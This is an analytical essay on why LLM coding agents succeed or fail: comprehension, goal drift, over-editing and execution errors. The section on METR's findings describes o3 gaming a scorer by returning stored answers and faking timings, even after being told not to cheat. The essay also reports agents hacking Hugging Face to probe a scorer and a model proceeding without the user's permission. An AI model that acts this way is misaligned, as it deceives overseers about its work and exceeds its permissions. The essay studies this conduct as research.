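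Gemini's success with random names does not seem to come from recognising familiar puzzles underneath them. Its written reasoning shows that it identified four of the eight domains from their structure. If recognition explained the results, Gemini should have held up better in those four. But it solved 7 fewer problems than before out of 104 in those domains, and also 7 fewer out of 141 in the four it never identified.

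These problems were new and had no familiar wording, so copying can't explain the long valid plans. But the models may be applying standard methods they learned from text. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers, a well-known strategy that avoids most of the difficulty in choosing an order.

GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes when the names became random, so it relied on the names, but not necessarily as shallow cues. A reader can infer something about what an action does from words like "drive" and "truck", just as a programmer can from the name `log_in`. The test can't distinguish a model that uses what the words mean from one that uses only which words tend to appear together.

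### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that written reasoning breaks down once a problem is complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
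- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as models with it, or better, but reasoning helped on harder ones. Beyond some level of difficulty, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models began to fail at eight, which takes 255. Near the point where they began to fail, models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying a correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that these models might be reaching a fundamental barrier.

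Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment was at fault. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest objection concerns river crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so failures on those cases should not count. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, making only about four correct moves.

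Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi mainly measured how much a model would write. One model had stopped with the explanation "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the limit of 64,000 would be reached at around 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. That could explain incomplete answers, but not why Claude made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks when it got more than 100 moves right with ten.

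*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which revisits the Tower of Hanoi and river crossing puzzles, describes the falling amount of reasoning as a sign that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish. But a model that had lost track of the puzzle might also write less.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the program. Still, the result separates knowing a method from writing out hundreds of moves with it. Shojaee and colleagues had shown that models were bad at writing out the moves, since even giving them the algorithm didn't help. This weakness matters less for an agent, because it can run the program.

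Later models have weakened the idea of a fundamental barrier. Corrêa and colleagues checked several plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid one of 1,729 steps without running any code. They didn't test the Tower of Hanoi or river crossing, so models may still find the original puzzles hard. But the 1,729-step plan shows that the collapse in 2025 didn't reflect a general limit on how long a plan a language model can write correctly.

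### Keeping to a goal as results come in

In a puzzle, the rules determine the result of every move, but a coding agent can't know its test results in advance. Suppose the agent converts the typed email address to lower case, as planned, and the login test passes. Then another test fails because some old accounts in the database contain capital letters, and the change has locked those users out. The agent now has to try a different fix for the same goal, perhaps by making the comparison ignore capitals. If it only followed the written plan, it would report success after the first test.

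An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested models on the parts of a task and used the results to estimate how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. The tasks involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. Most models did worse than estimated. Encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

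The login agent would have the same kind of shortfall if it could list every program that calls `log_in` when asked but changed the function without checking. Its programmer might conclude that it didn't understand the restriction, when it hadn't made the effort to apply it.

Agents can also lose a goal gradually. Rauno Arike and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They stated a goal in the system prompt and then exposed the agent to competing aims over a long run. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Models more inclined to repeat patterns in a growing context drifted more. This failure is more parrot-like than most, since such an agent seems to continue its own recent behaviour at the expense of the instruction.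 The taxi model's signal for its position similarly weakened late in a journey.

Both studies used models that are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The two measurements are still useful because a pass rate alone can't show whether an agent lacked an ability, didn't apply it or lost track of its purpose.

### What would count as having a goal

The login goal comes from the user, and with a different prompt the agent would do something else. Some critics say that a model has no goals of its own and only continues the user's text. But getting a goal from someone else doesn't rule out trying to reach it, since employees try to complete tasks that other people assign them.

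In behavioural terms, a system has a goal if its actions keep leading to the same outcome when circumstances change, and it stops once it reaches that outcome. A programmer could test this by moving `log_in` to another file, disabling the usual test command, or secretly fixing the fault before the agent starts. An agent with the goal would find the function, look for another way to run the test, or report that there was nothing to fix. An agent that only produced a typical repair session might edit a function that already worked. A system can meet this definition to varying degrees, and the results on drift suggest that models have met it imperfectly.

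On a stronger reading, planning towards a goal requires an internal state that represents the outcome and guides the steps towards it. This applies Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, which concern a planned word, to a state of affairs. Haiku's "rabbit" features come close for a line of verse, because suppressing them changes both the ending and the words leading up to it. None of the rhyme studies looked for a comparable state during a long task, such as one representing "other programs still work". Hanna and Ameisen expect such goals to be harder to trace, because they may affect many actions without producing a single word that reveals them.

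No experiment could satisfy a critic who dismisses every goal a model pursues as borrowed from its users or training. That standard would also cast doubt on people's goals, which come partly from evolution and upbringing.

Salvaggio warns that people are now tempted to see "thoughtful intent" in code as well as in text. That is a good reason not to infer a goal from one well-organised program. The warning doesn't apply to the test with the secret repair, because its result doesn't depend on a reader's impression of the code.

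Saying that a model "only continues the text" doesn't offer a rival explanation of how it pursues a goal. When the text contains a goal and a new error message, a good continuation is an action that serves the goal and takes the error into account. Critics still have to explain how the model finds that action.

### Whether the written plan drives the action

A model's account of its own process can be wrong, so the plan that the login agent wrote before its first command may not be the reason for what it did next. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the network, one path had estimated that the sum was near 92, another had computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two results gave 95. Presumably, the model had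 learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had learned to do them in another way.

That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning that comes first can mislead too. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it, and they note that the same applies to newer reasoning models. A reader of Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* pointed out that this resembles the rhyme experiment. In one of Anthropic's mathematical examples, the model settles on the final number and then writes steps that lead to it, just as it settles on "rabbit" and then writes a line that ends with it. If the comparison holds, better planning could make written reasoning less trustworthy, because the same ability lets a model justify a conclusion it has already reached.

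But written reasoning isn't always a justification after the fact. QwQ-32B needed thousands of tokens to solve renamed blocks problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. This suggests that writing helped the models plan, although length doesn't prove that each step mattered. Hanna and Ameisen also mention earlier experiments in which researchers read models' reasoning and caught them pursuing hidden aims. A written plan is probably most informative when the model couldn't do the task without writing.

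The login repair may be easy enough that an agent settles on an edit almost at once and then writes a sensible plan to fit it. A programmer could test this by stopping the agent after it has written "keep both inputs of `log_in`", changing the line to "the inputs may change", and letting it continue. If the agent makes the same edit either way, that line probably wasn't what kept the inputs unchanged. The programmer would need to repeat the comparison several times because the output is partly random. Without such a test, a plan that states the restriction correctly is good evidence that the agent registered it, but weaker evidence that the restriction influenced the edit.

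## When agents do the wrong thing, whether they misunderstood

Suppose the login agent gets the test to pass by giving `log_in` a third input, although the programmer asked it to leave the public interface alone. The request may have been ambiguous, because an optional input doesn't break existing programs, and some programmers wouldn't count it as a change to the interface. The agent may have misread a clear request. It may have understood the restriction but been unable to find a repair that respected it. Or it may have understood the restriction, been able to respect it, and added the input anyway.

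To tell these apart, the programmer has to look beyond the edited code.

| Diagnosis | What the programmer would observe |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Several competent programmers, given the same request and code, disagree about whether the third input is allowed |
| Misreading | The programmers agree, but the agent's answers reveal a different reading, such as "don't change the login page", and correcting it changes the edit |
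| Inability | The agent states the restriction correctly and tries to respect it, but still fails after a reminder, while a hint about the repair helps |
| Non-compliance | The agent states the restriction correctly and makes a permitted repair when the shortcut is blocked, but takes the shortcut when it is available |

Inability and noncompliance can overlap. An agent that can't find a permitted repair could say so. If it adds the input without mentioning it, it has also failed to comply.

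A simple first check is to add a sentence that spells out what the programmer wants and run the agent several more times. If the edit changes, the agent probably lacked some information or drew the wrong conclusion from what it had. If the edit stays the same, it is more likely that the agent can't do what the programmer wants or isn't complying. Several research teams have run versions of this check.

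### Requests with the details removed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made requests vague on purpose in *Ambig-SWE*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified as a short summary without most of the detail, such as error messages and code. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary plus questions to a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report and a list of the files that needed changing. If neither contained the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information.

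When the prompt required agents to ask questions, every model repaired significantly more faults than it did from the summary alone, up to 74% more. None did as well as it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89% of its full-report score, and Llama 3.1 70B did worst, at 54%. A model that gained 74% by asking and ended at 80% of its full-report score would have repaired only about 46% as many faults from the summary alone as from the full report.

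Agents seldom asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. In a second experiment, each agent received either the full report or the summary and could decide whether to ask. An ideal agent would ask only about the summaries. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the summaries. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, this fell to 18%, and it asked about only 3% of the full reports. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same encouragement, asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at repairing software from full reports.

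An agent that asks no questions may still have noticed that something was missing and decided to guess or search the code. But Qwen 3 Coder seems to have followed a fixed routine. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it searched the code for them anyway, and it did slightly worse in those cases than in the others.

The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per fault and Qwen 3 Coder six, with similar repair rates. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details a user wouldn't know. To follow the Claude models' example, the login agent should look up which programs call `log_in`, then ask the programmer whether an optional input counts as a change. *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases training on similar findings. It measures how much different types of missing information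 affect success and uses the results to design rewards for useful questions.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that real reports, even vague ones, tend to contain more error messages and code than their summaries did, and that real users may be less cooperative than the simulated one. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can fail because it didn't ask for a missing detail, even when it is capable of making the repair.

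### Repairing what isn't broken

A request can also be clear but out of date. If a colleague has already fixed the login function, the agent should report this and leave the code alone. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested this with 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the correct fix to each program, then gave the agent the old bug report. The agent could edit tests and documentation, but any change to the program's code counted as a failure. Across five models, agents made such changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

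The results depended heavily on the instructions that came with the report. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address it | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the fault; if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

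The last two instructions both made the agent check whether the fault still existed. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model read the records of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. It judged that in 79.5% of runs with the third instruction and 81.0% with the fourth, the agent had recognised that the fault was already fixed. So with the third instruction, the agent must have edited the code in at least 14% of runs despite recognising that there was nothing to fix. The 14% figure is approximate because the judging model missed about a quarter of the behaviours that human readers had marked in a sample.

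Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents can detect when a fault is gone but misjudge what counts as success, probably because nearly all their training tasks required a change. This seems right but incomplete. One sentence prevented many of the edits, so the agents' tendency to make them wasn't fixed. But a bug report does imply that its writer expects a repair, and a careful programmer might add a safeguard too. Without a comparison with people doing the same tasks, it's hard to say how many of the edits a reasonable reader would also have made.

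The fourth instruction, which had helped, also did some harm. In 150 tasks, the program contained a faulty repair that agents were supposed to correct. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of cases with the bug report alone, and in 93.6% with the fourth instruction. The instruction made agents hold back more often whether or not the code was correct, whereas an agent that had gained a better grasp of the situation would have held back only when it was correct.

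Newer models also edit code that needs no changes. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five proposed changes that were already correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. When a separate checking program reported nothing to fix, every agent left the code alone. Five changes are a small sample, though, and the word "fix" suggests that something is wrong.

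In the larger sample of *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), all of the agent's own tests passed at some point in 4,860 runs, and the agent kept editing afterwards in 62% of them. Most of this extra editing did little harm because the changes usually cancelled out or affected only tests, documentation and settings.

### What the words say and what the writer wants

An agent can follow an instruction literally, or it can infer what the writer would want in the circumstances. A literal reading of "without changing the public interface" rules out even an optional third input. But if the programmer only cares that other programs keep running, the optional input is fine. Reading literally makes the agent more predictable, but it fails when the writer has overlooked something or the situation has changed. Inferring what the writer wants can handle those cases, but a wrong inference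 can lead the agent to do something the writer would have refused.

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md with standing instructions for coding agents. When the file is out of date, an agent has to choose between following it and following the existing code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the two conflicted. Only about 4% of the agents' choices agreed with the code, but 91.4% did after the researchers added a single sentence. Without that sentence, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

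These agents followed a written instruction, so it isn't obvious that they misunderstood anything. A file that disagrees with the code may be out of date, or it may describe a change the team wants to make. But with the added sentence, the agents reported the conflicts they found in every run, so they were evidently able to notice them. A person who noticed such a conflict would probably mention it before rewriting nine files.

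Developers have to decide how much an agent should infer. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty in an interview for Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". An agent that does only what its instructions explicitly allow may give up at the first obstacle, while one that infers broad permission may use tools and services that nobody meant it to touch. No single default suits both problems, so it seems more sensible to let an agent infer freely when a wrong guess is easy to undo, such as when naming a new test, and have it ask when other people's programs could break.

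### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

Extra instructions changed what agents did in the cases so far, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases in which they made little difference. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave models programming and AI research tasks and scored the results automatically. Some models raised their scores by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scorer had stored, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

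METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered "no" every time, so it doesn't seem to have misread this task. On some other tasks where it had exploited the scorer, o3 reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted, so misreading or ambiguity could explain those cases. METR left another task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether models had broken the rules to raise their scores or had forgotten them.

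For one task, METR added various instructions to the prompt, such as a request not to cheat, and ran o3 20 times with each. Most runs still included a plan to exploit the scorer. According to figures reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the rate was 80% (16 runs) with the original prompt and 95% (19 runs) when the prompt told o3 to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. A smaller test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 exploited its tasks far more than the other models tested, often after being told not to.

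Perhaps o3 looked for a shortcut because it couldn't write a fast enough program. That doesn't explain why it used the shortcut, because it could have submitted a slower program that worked or said that it had failed. METR suggests that models might treat such tasks as games in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge. If so, o3's "no" would be harder to interpret, because o3 could have regarded the user's stated intention as part of the game. Even when the prompt said that the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 exploited the scorer in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that this story was somewhat contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

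o3 also didn't usually behave this way. METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could read the whole scoring program. On one of those tasks, it occurred in every run. People who did METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

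More recent agents have also gone beyond what anyone asked of them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They were apparently trying to find out how the scoring program for their security test worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone ahead with tasks in internal tests without asking the user's permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Neither case by itself shows whether the agents had understood the limits they crossed.

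### Whether the model's own answer is evidence

A critic could object that o3's "no" is a product of training. Developers train models to disapprove of cheating, and METR's question hints that something was wrong with the plan, so "no" may be the likely answer regardless of what o3 had worked out about the task. Asking ten times doesn't rule this out, because ten samples from the same distribution show only that the answer is stable.

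The objection would be stronger if o3 always gave the same answer. It said "yes" about some of its other shortcuts, so its answers must depend on something about the task, though that might not be the user's intention. To find out, researchers could show a model pairs of plans that differ only in that one solves the task and the other fools the scorer, and vary the question so that it sometimes hints at "yes". If the answers still followed that difference, then the model could tell what the user wanted. It wouldn't matter that it had learned this in training, since people also learn from others what counts as cheating.

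But a model that can judge a plan afterwards may not have used that judgement when it chose the plan. After all, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it did addition. METR does have some evidence from before o3 was questioned. In a comment in its program, o3 called the program an "Ultra-fast solution for the Kaggle scorer" and described how the grader's timing calls would be skipped. OpenAI also ran METR's classifier on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries. METR read the examples that the classifier flagged most strongly and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking.

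So o3 had worked out how to fool the scorer before it did so. This is good evidence that it understood the scorer, but weaker evidence that it had registered, at that point, that the user would object. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents the user's objection while the model is choosing a plan, then strengthen that state and see whether the model chooses differently.

Models are also much less reliable when the fault in their work is less obvious. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* gave models successful repairs that the same or closely related models had written, and asked them to justify each piece of code and drop any they couldn't justify. They dropped only 36% of the unneeded pieces, and about a third of the pieces they dropped were needed. If the login agent says that its third input respects the programmer's request, the programmer should still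 check.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The idea that a machine could know what people want and not act on it is older than language models. Rob Bensinger of MIRI described it in 2013 in "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagined programmers who write a goal into an early AI system before they fully understand human values. The system later becomes intelligent enough to work out what they meant, but it still pursues the goal they wrote. They can't avoid this by telling it to adopt the right values once it understands them, because they would have to put that instruction into code too, and the system would follow the code as written.

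Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had told a related story about someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be farther from the building's centre, and the machine granting the wish throws her out instead of carrying her to safety.

GPT-4 wouldn't make that mistake if someone asked it for a rescue plan. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider part of the problem easier than they had thought. He agreed that they had never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand people, but said they had also expected difficulty with a separate task, producing an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. GPT-4 could come close to this in plain text, where anyone could inspect its judgements, and it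 generally did what users intended instead of what they literally said. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also pointed out that Bensinger's genie does care about the goal its programmers gave it, and pursues that goal too exactly.

Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was making it prefer those things. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because it left more to get right in the system's preferences, however well the system could predict people.

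Other people debated whether GPT-4's judgement was of any use for this. One compared it to an instruction to dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, which is short but which nobody thinks would solve the problem. Someone else objected that a stranger on the phone would be slow and would know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it. Several people asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, in some sense, but asked whether much more powerful systems would keep doing so under pressure. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their rules.

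METR's results for o3 partly support both sides. The ten "no" answers fit Barnett's claim that a model can say what people want, but o3 had acted otherwise, which is closer to what MIRI had warned about. The mechanism differs from Bensinger's, because nobody wrote a goal into o3. But METR suggests that training had rewarded high scores on similar tasks, and such scores imperfectly reflect what developers want. The habits that earned high scores could then persist in a model that could describe the developers' real aim, much as Bensinger's badly written goal persists in a system that has come to understand its programmers.

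The parallel is limited because Bensinger's genie always pursues the wrong goal, whereas o3 exploited the scorer in fewer than one in a hundred runs on METR's broader set of tasks. We can also infer little about a superintelligence from o3's behavior, but that behavior shows that training a model to understand instructions better won't necessarily make it follow them.

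## Whether better comprehension explains the progress of agents

An agent that understands a request may still not carry it out, but better comprehension could be the main reason agents have become more useful. Language models already wrote fluently by 2022. InstructGPT could produce a clear paragraph or a plausible function, but nobody could have relied on it to fix a faulty program unsupervised. In the login repair, the agent writes a few commands, a short edit and a report, but it has to read the request, several files and every test result. The argument is that if models could already do the writing, agents must have become useful since then because models got better at reading requests, code, documents and tool results.

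The thesis that better comprehension explains the progress of agents has no settled name or well-known defender, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* comes close to stating it when it claims "substantial improvements in understanding user intent", but a company's praise for its own product is weak evidence.

*Why LLMs Can't Build Software*, an August 2025 blog post by the code editor company Zed, gives the thesis some indirect support. It describes programming as a loop in which engineers form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a mental model of what the code does, and fix the differences. Zed judged that language models wrote code well but couldn't keep either mental model clear. When a test failed, they guessed whether to change the code or the test. If that was right, and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks,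 they have presumably become better at keeping track of requirements and code. But Zed gave no measurements, and an agent that guesses after a failed test may simply be bad at planning.

The thesis also relies on too quick an inference from what agents write to how well they read. Besides understanding its instructions, an agent has to choose its steps, carry them out without mistakes and follow the restrictions it has understood. Agents could have improved at any of these while their comprehension stayed the same.

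### Rival explanations

Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, so agents may simply have learned which actions tend to succeed. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), a programmer recalls asking why models that are good at other coding work write such poor tests, and being told that models get their abilities from the training environments people build for them. The remark is hearsay, but it fits Amazon's training recipe, which had a separate round for each kind of work.

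Reinforcement learning may itself improve comprehension, so the two are not strictly competing explanations for the progress of agents. For example, Amazon's instruction-following round of training made its model better at handling instructions spread over a whole conversation. Judging whether better comprehension explains the progress therefore requires knowing what the training changed in the model.

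Models also write more reasoning before they act. They can use it to interpret the request, but also to compare plans or do arithmetic.

Harnesses have improved too. Salvaggio credits some of the gain in reliability to systems that produce many more outputs and then average them or have other agents verify them. He adds that people expect failures in code to be visible and correctable. In the notes, the programmer reports that having independent agents reproduce an alleged bug removed many false reports, and concludes that a reasonable set-up around the model matters at least as much as having the newest model.

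Finally, agents may make fewer slips per step, such as typing the wrong file name or losing count. An improvement too small to notice in a single answer could make a large difference over a long task.

### How much a better reading of the request could add

A simple calculation shows how these explanations compare. Suppose an agent reads the request correctly with probability c and then has to get n steps right, each with probability p. Its chance of success is

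$$S=c\,p^{\,n}$$

The values below are invented, for a task of 50 steps.

| Agent | c | p | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 0.80 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Reads requests better | 0.95 | 0.98 | 35% |
| Makes fewer errors per step | 0.80 | 0.995 | 62% |
| Does both | 0.95 | 0.995 | 74% |

Because c and the step probabilities multiply, their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\frac{S_1}{S_0}=\ln\frac{c_1}{c_0}+n\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

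The total gain is 0.93, of which 0.17 comes from c and 0.76 from p, so better reading of the request accounts for about 18% of the improvement. This share depends on the task's length, because the agent reads the request once but can make a mistake at every step. With these values, c contributes more than p only on tasks of 11 steps or fewer. Better reading could therefore explain much of the progress of chatbots that answer questions, but little of that of agents that work for hours.

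But an agent also reads at every step. After each command, it has to work out what the result says before it can act on it. Let r be the chance that it reads the last result correctly and a the chance that it then acts correctly, so that p = ra and

$$S=c\,(ra)^n$$

The same rise in p, from 0.98 to 0.995, can now come from either part.

| What improved at each step | r | a | Share of the total gain due to comprehension |
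|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.998 throughout | 0.982 to 0.997 | 18% |
| Both equally | 0.990 to 0.9975 | 0.990 to 0.9975 | 59% |
| Reading only | 0.982 to 0.997 | 0.998 throughout | 100% |

The success rates of all three agents rise from 29% to 74%, so we can't tell from those rates which of them improved its comprehension. The narrow thesis, that agents improved because they understand requests better, explains little of the gain on long tasks, whatever happens inside each step. The broad thesis, which also counts understanding code and tool results, could explain all of the gain or hardly more than the narrow one does.

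### What happens when the plan is supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out steps when they have almost nothing else to work out. They gave models worked examples of the task and a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This setup supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary).

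All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, so they had understood the task. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, with 32 billion parameters, made an error in its totals within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Sinha and colleagues then tested the operations separately. Models could look up numbers almost perfectly over many turns, and could add pairs of numbers almost as well. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The models therefore struggled to keep track of a changing total while doing something else. This problem doesn't fit neatly into either r or a, because the model has to find its last answer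 in the context and use it to continue the total, which involves both reading and acting.

Earlier errors also made later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The higher this share, the less often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues its own pattern of mistakes. Goal drift in agents may have a similar cause.

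Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them aim for the right answer instead of the likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh. Models without such reasoning also did better when they were given only the last few turns, which makes it plausible that the improvement came from the harness.

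Reasoning also let models take more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed after a few steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each step failed independently, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540. The task hardly tests how well a model understands a request, so differences in understanding can't explain this gap.

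Taking a majority vote among many answers helped much less than reasoning, even when both used about the same number of tokens. This counts against Salvaggio's suggestion that averaging many outputs explains the gain in reliability, at least for tasks whose steps must be done in order. The result isn't evidence against checking outputs as an explanation, and checking is more useful when a program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

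Keeping a running total is very different from repairing software, and a real agent would write a program to do the adding. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their experiments show that execution can improve greatly even when there is almost nothing to interpret. This makes fewer errors per step a serious alternative to better comprehension as an explanation for agents' progress, but the experiments don't show that it is what improved coding agents.

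### What longer time horizons imply

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

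Sinha and colleagues derive how a horizon depends on errors per step. Adding c to their formula gives the number of steps at which an agent succeeds with probability s:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln(s/c)}{\ln p}$$

In the invented example, the older agent's 50% horizon is about 23 steps. Reading the request perfectly would raise it only to 34 steps. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.995 would raise it to 94, even if the agent read requests no better.

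Assuming the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a task takes, the same formula implies that better reading of requests could explain METR's 90-fold increase only if GPT-4 misread nearly half of the requests, however short, and Claude Opus 4.5 misread almost none. That is hard to believe, because METR's tasks are largely well specified so that it can score the results automatically. The calculation is less decisive for long tasks if their instructions are also longer and easier to misread. Still, the narrow thesis can't plausibly explain most of this trend.

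The trend doesn't require a large improvement in anything else either. In Sinha and colleagues' formula, which leaves out c, doubling the horizon from 64 to 128 steps requires p to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%. They point out that gains per step can shrink while the length of task keeps growing exponentially. But we can't tell from METR's figures whether those small gains came from reading results better or from acting on them better. Because the tasks are clear, the figures are also weak evidence of how agents handle the vague requests that people often make.

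### The same model in two harnesses

Agents have more to work out in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains that agents receive no instructions and have to discover the rules and goals by playing. Their success therefore depends heavily on how well they interpret the result of each move, not on understanding a request.

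ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

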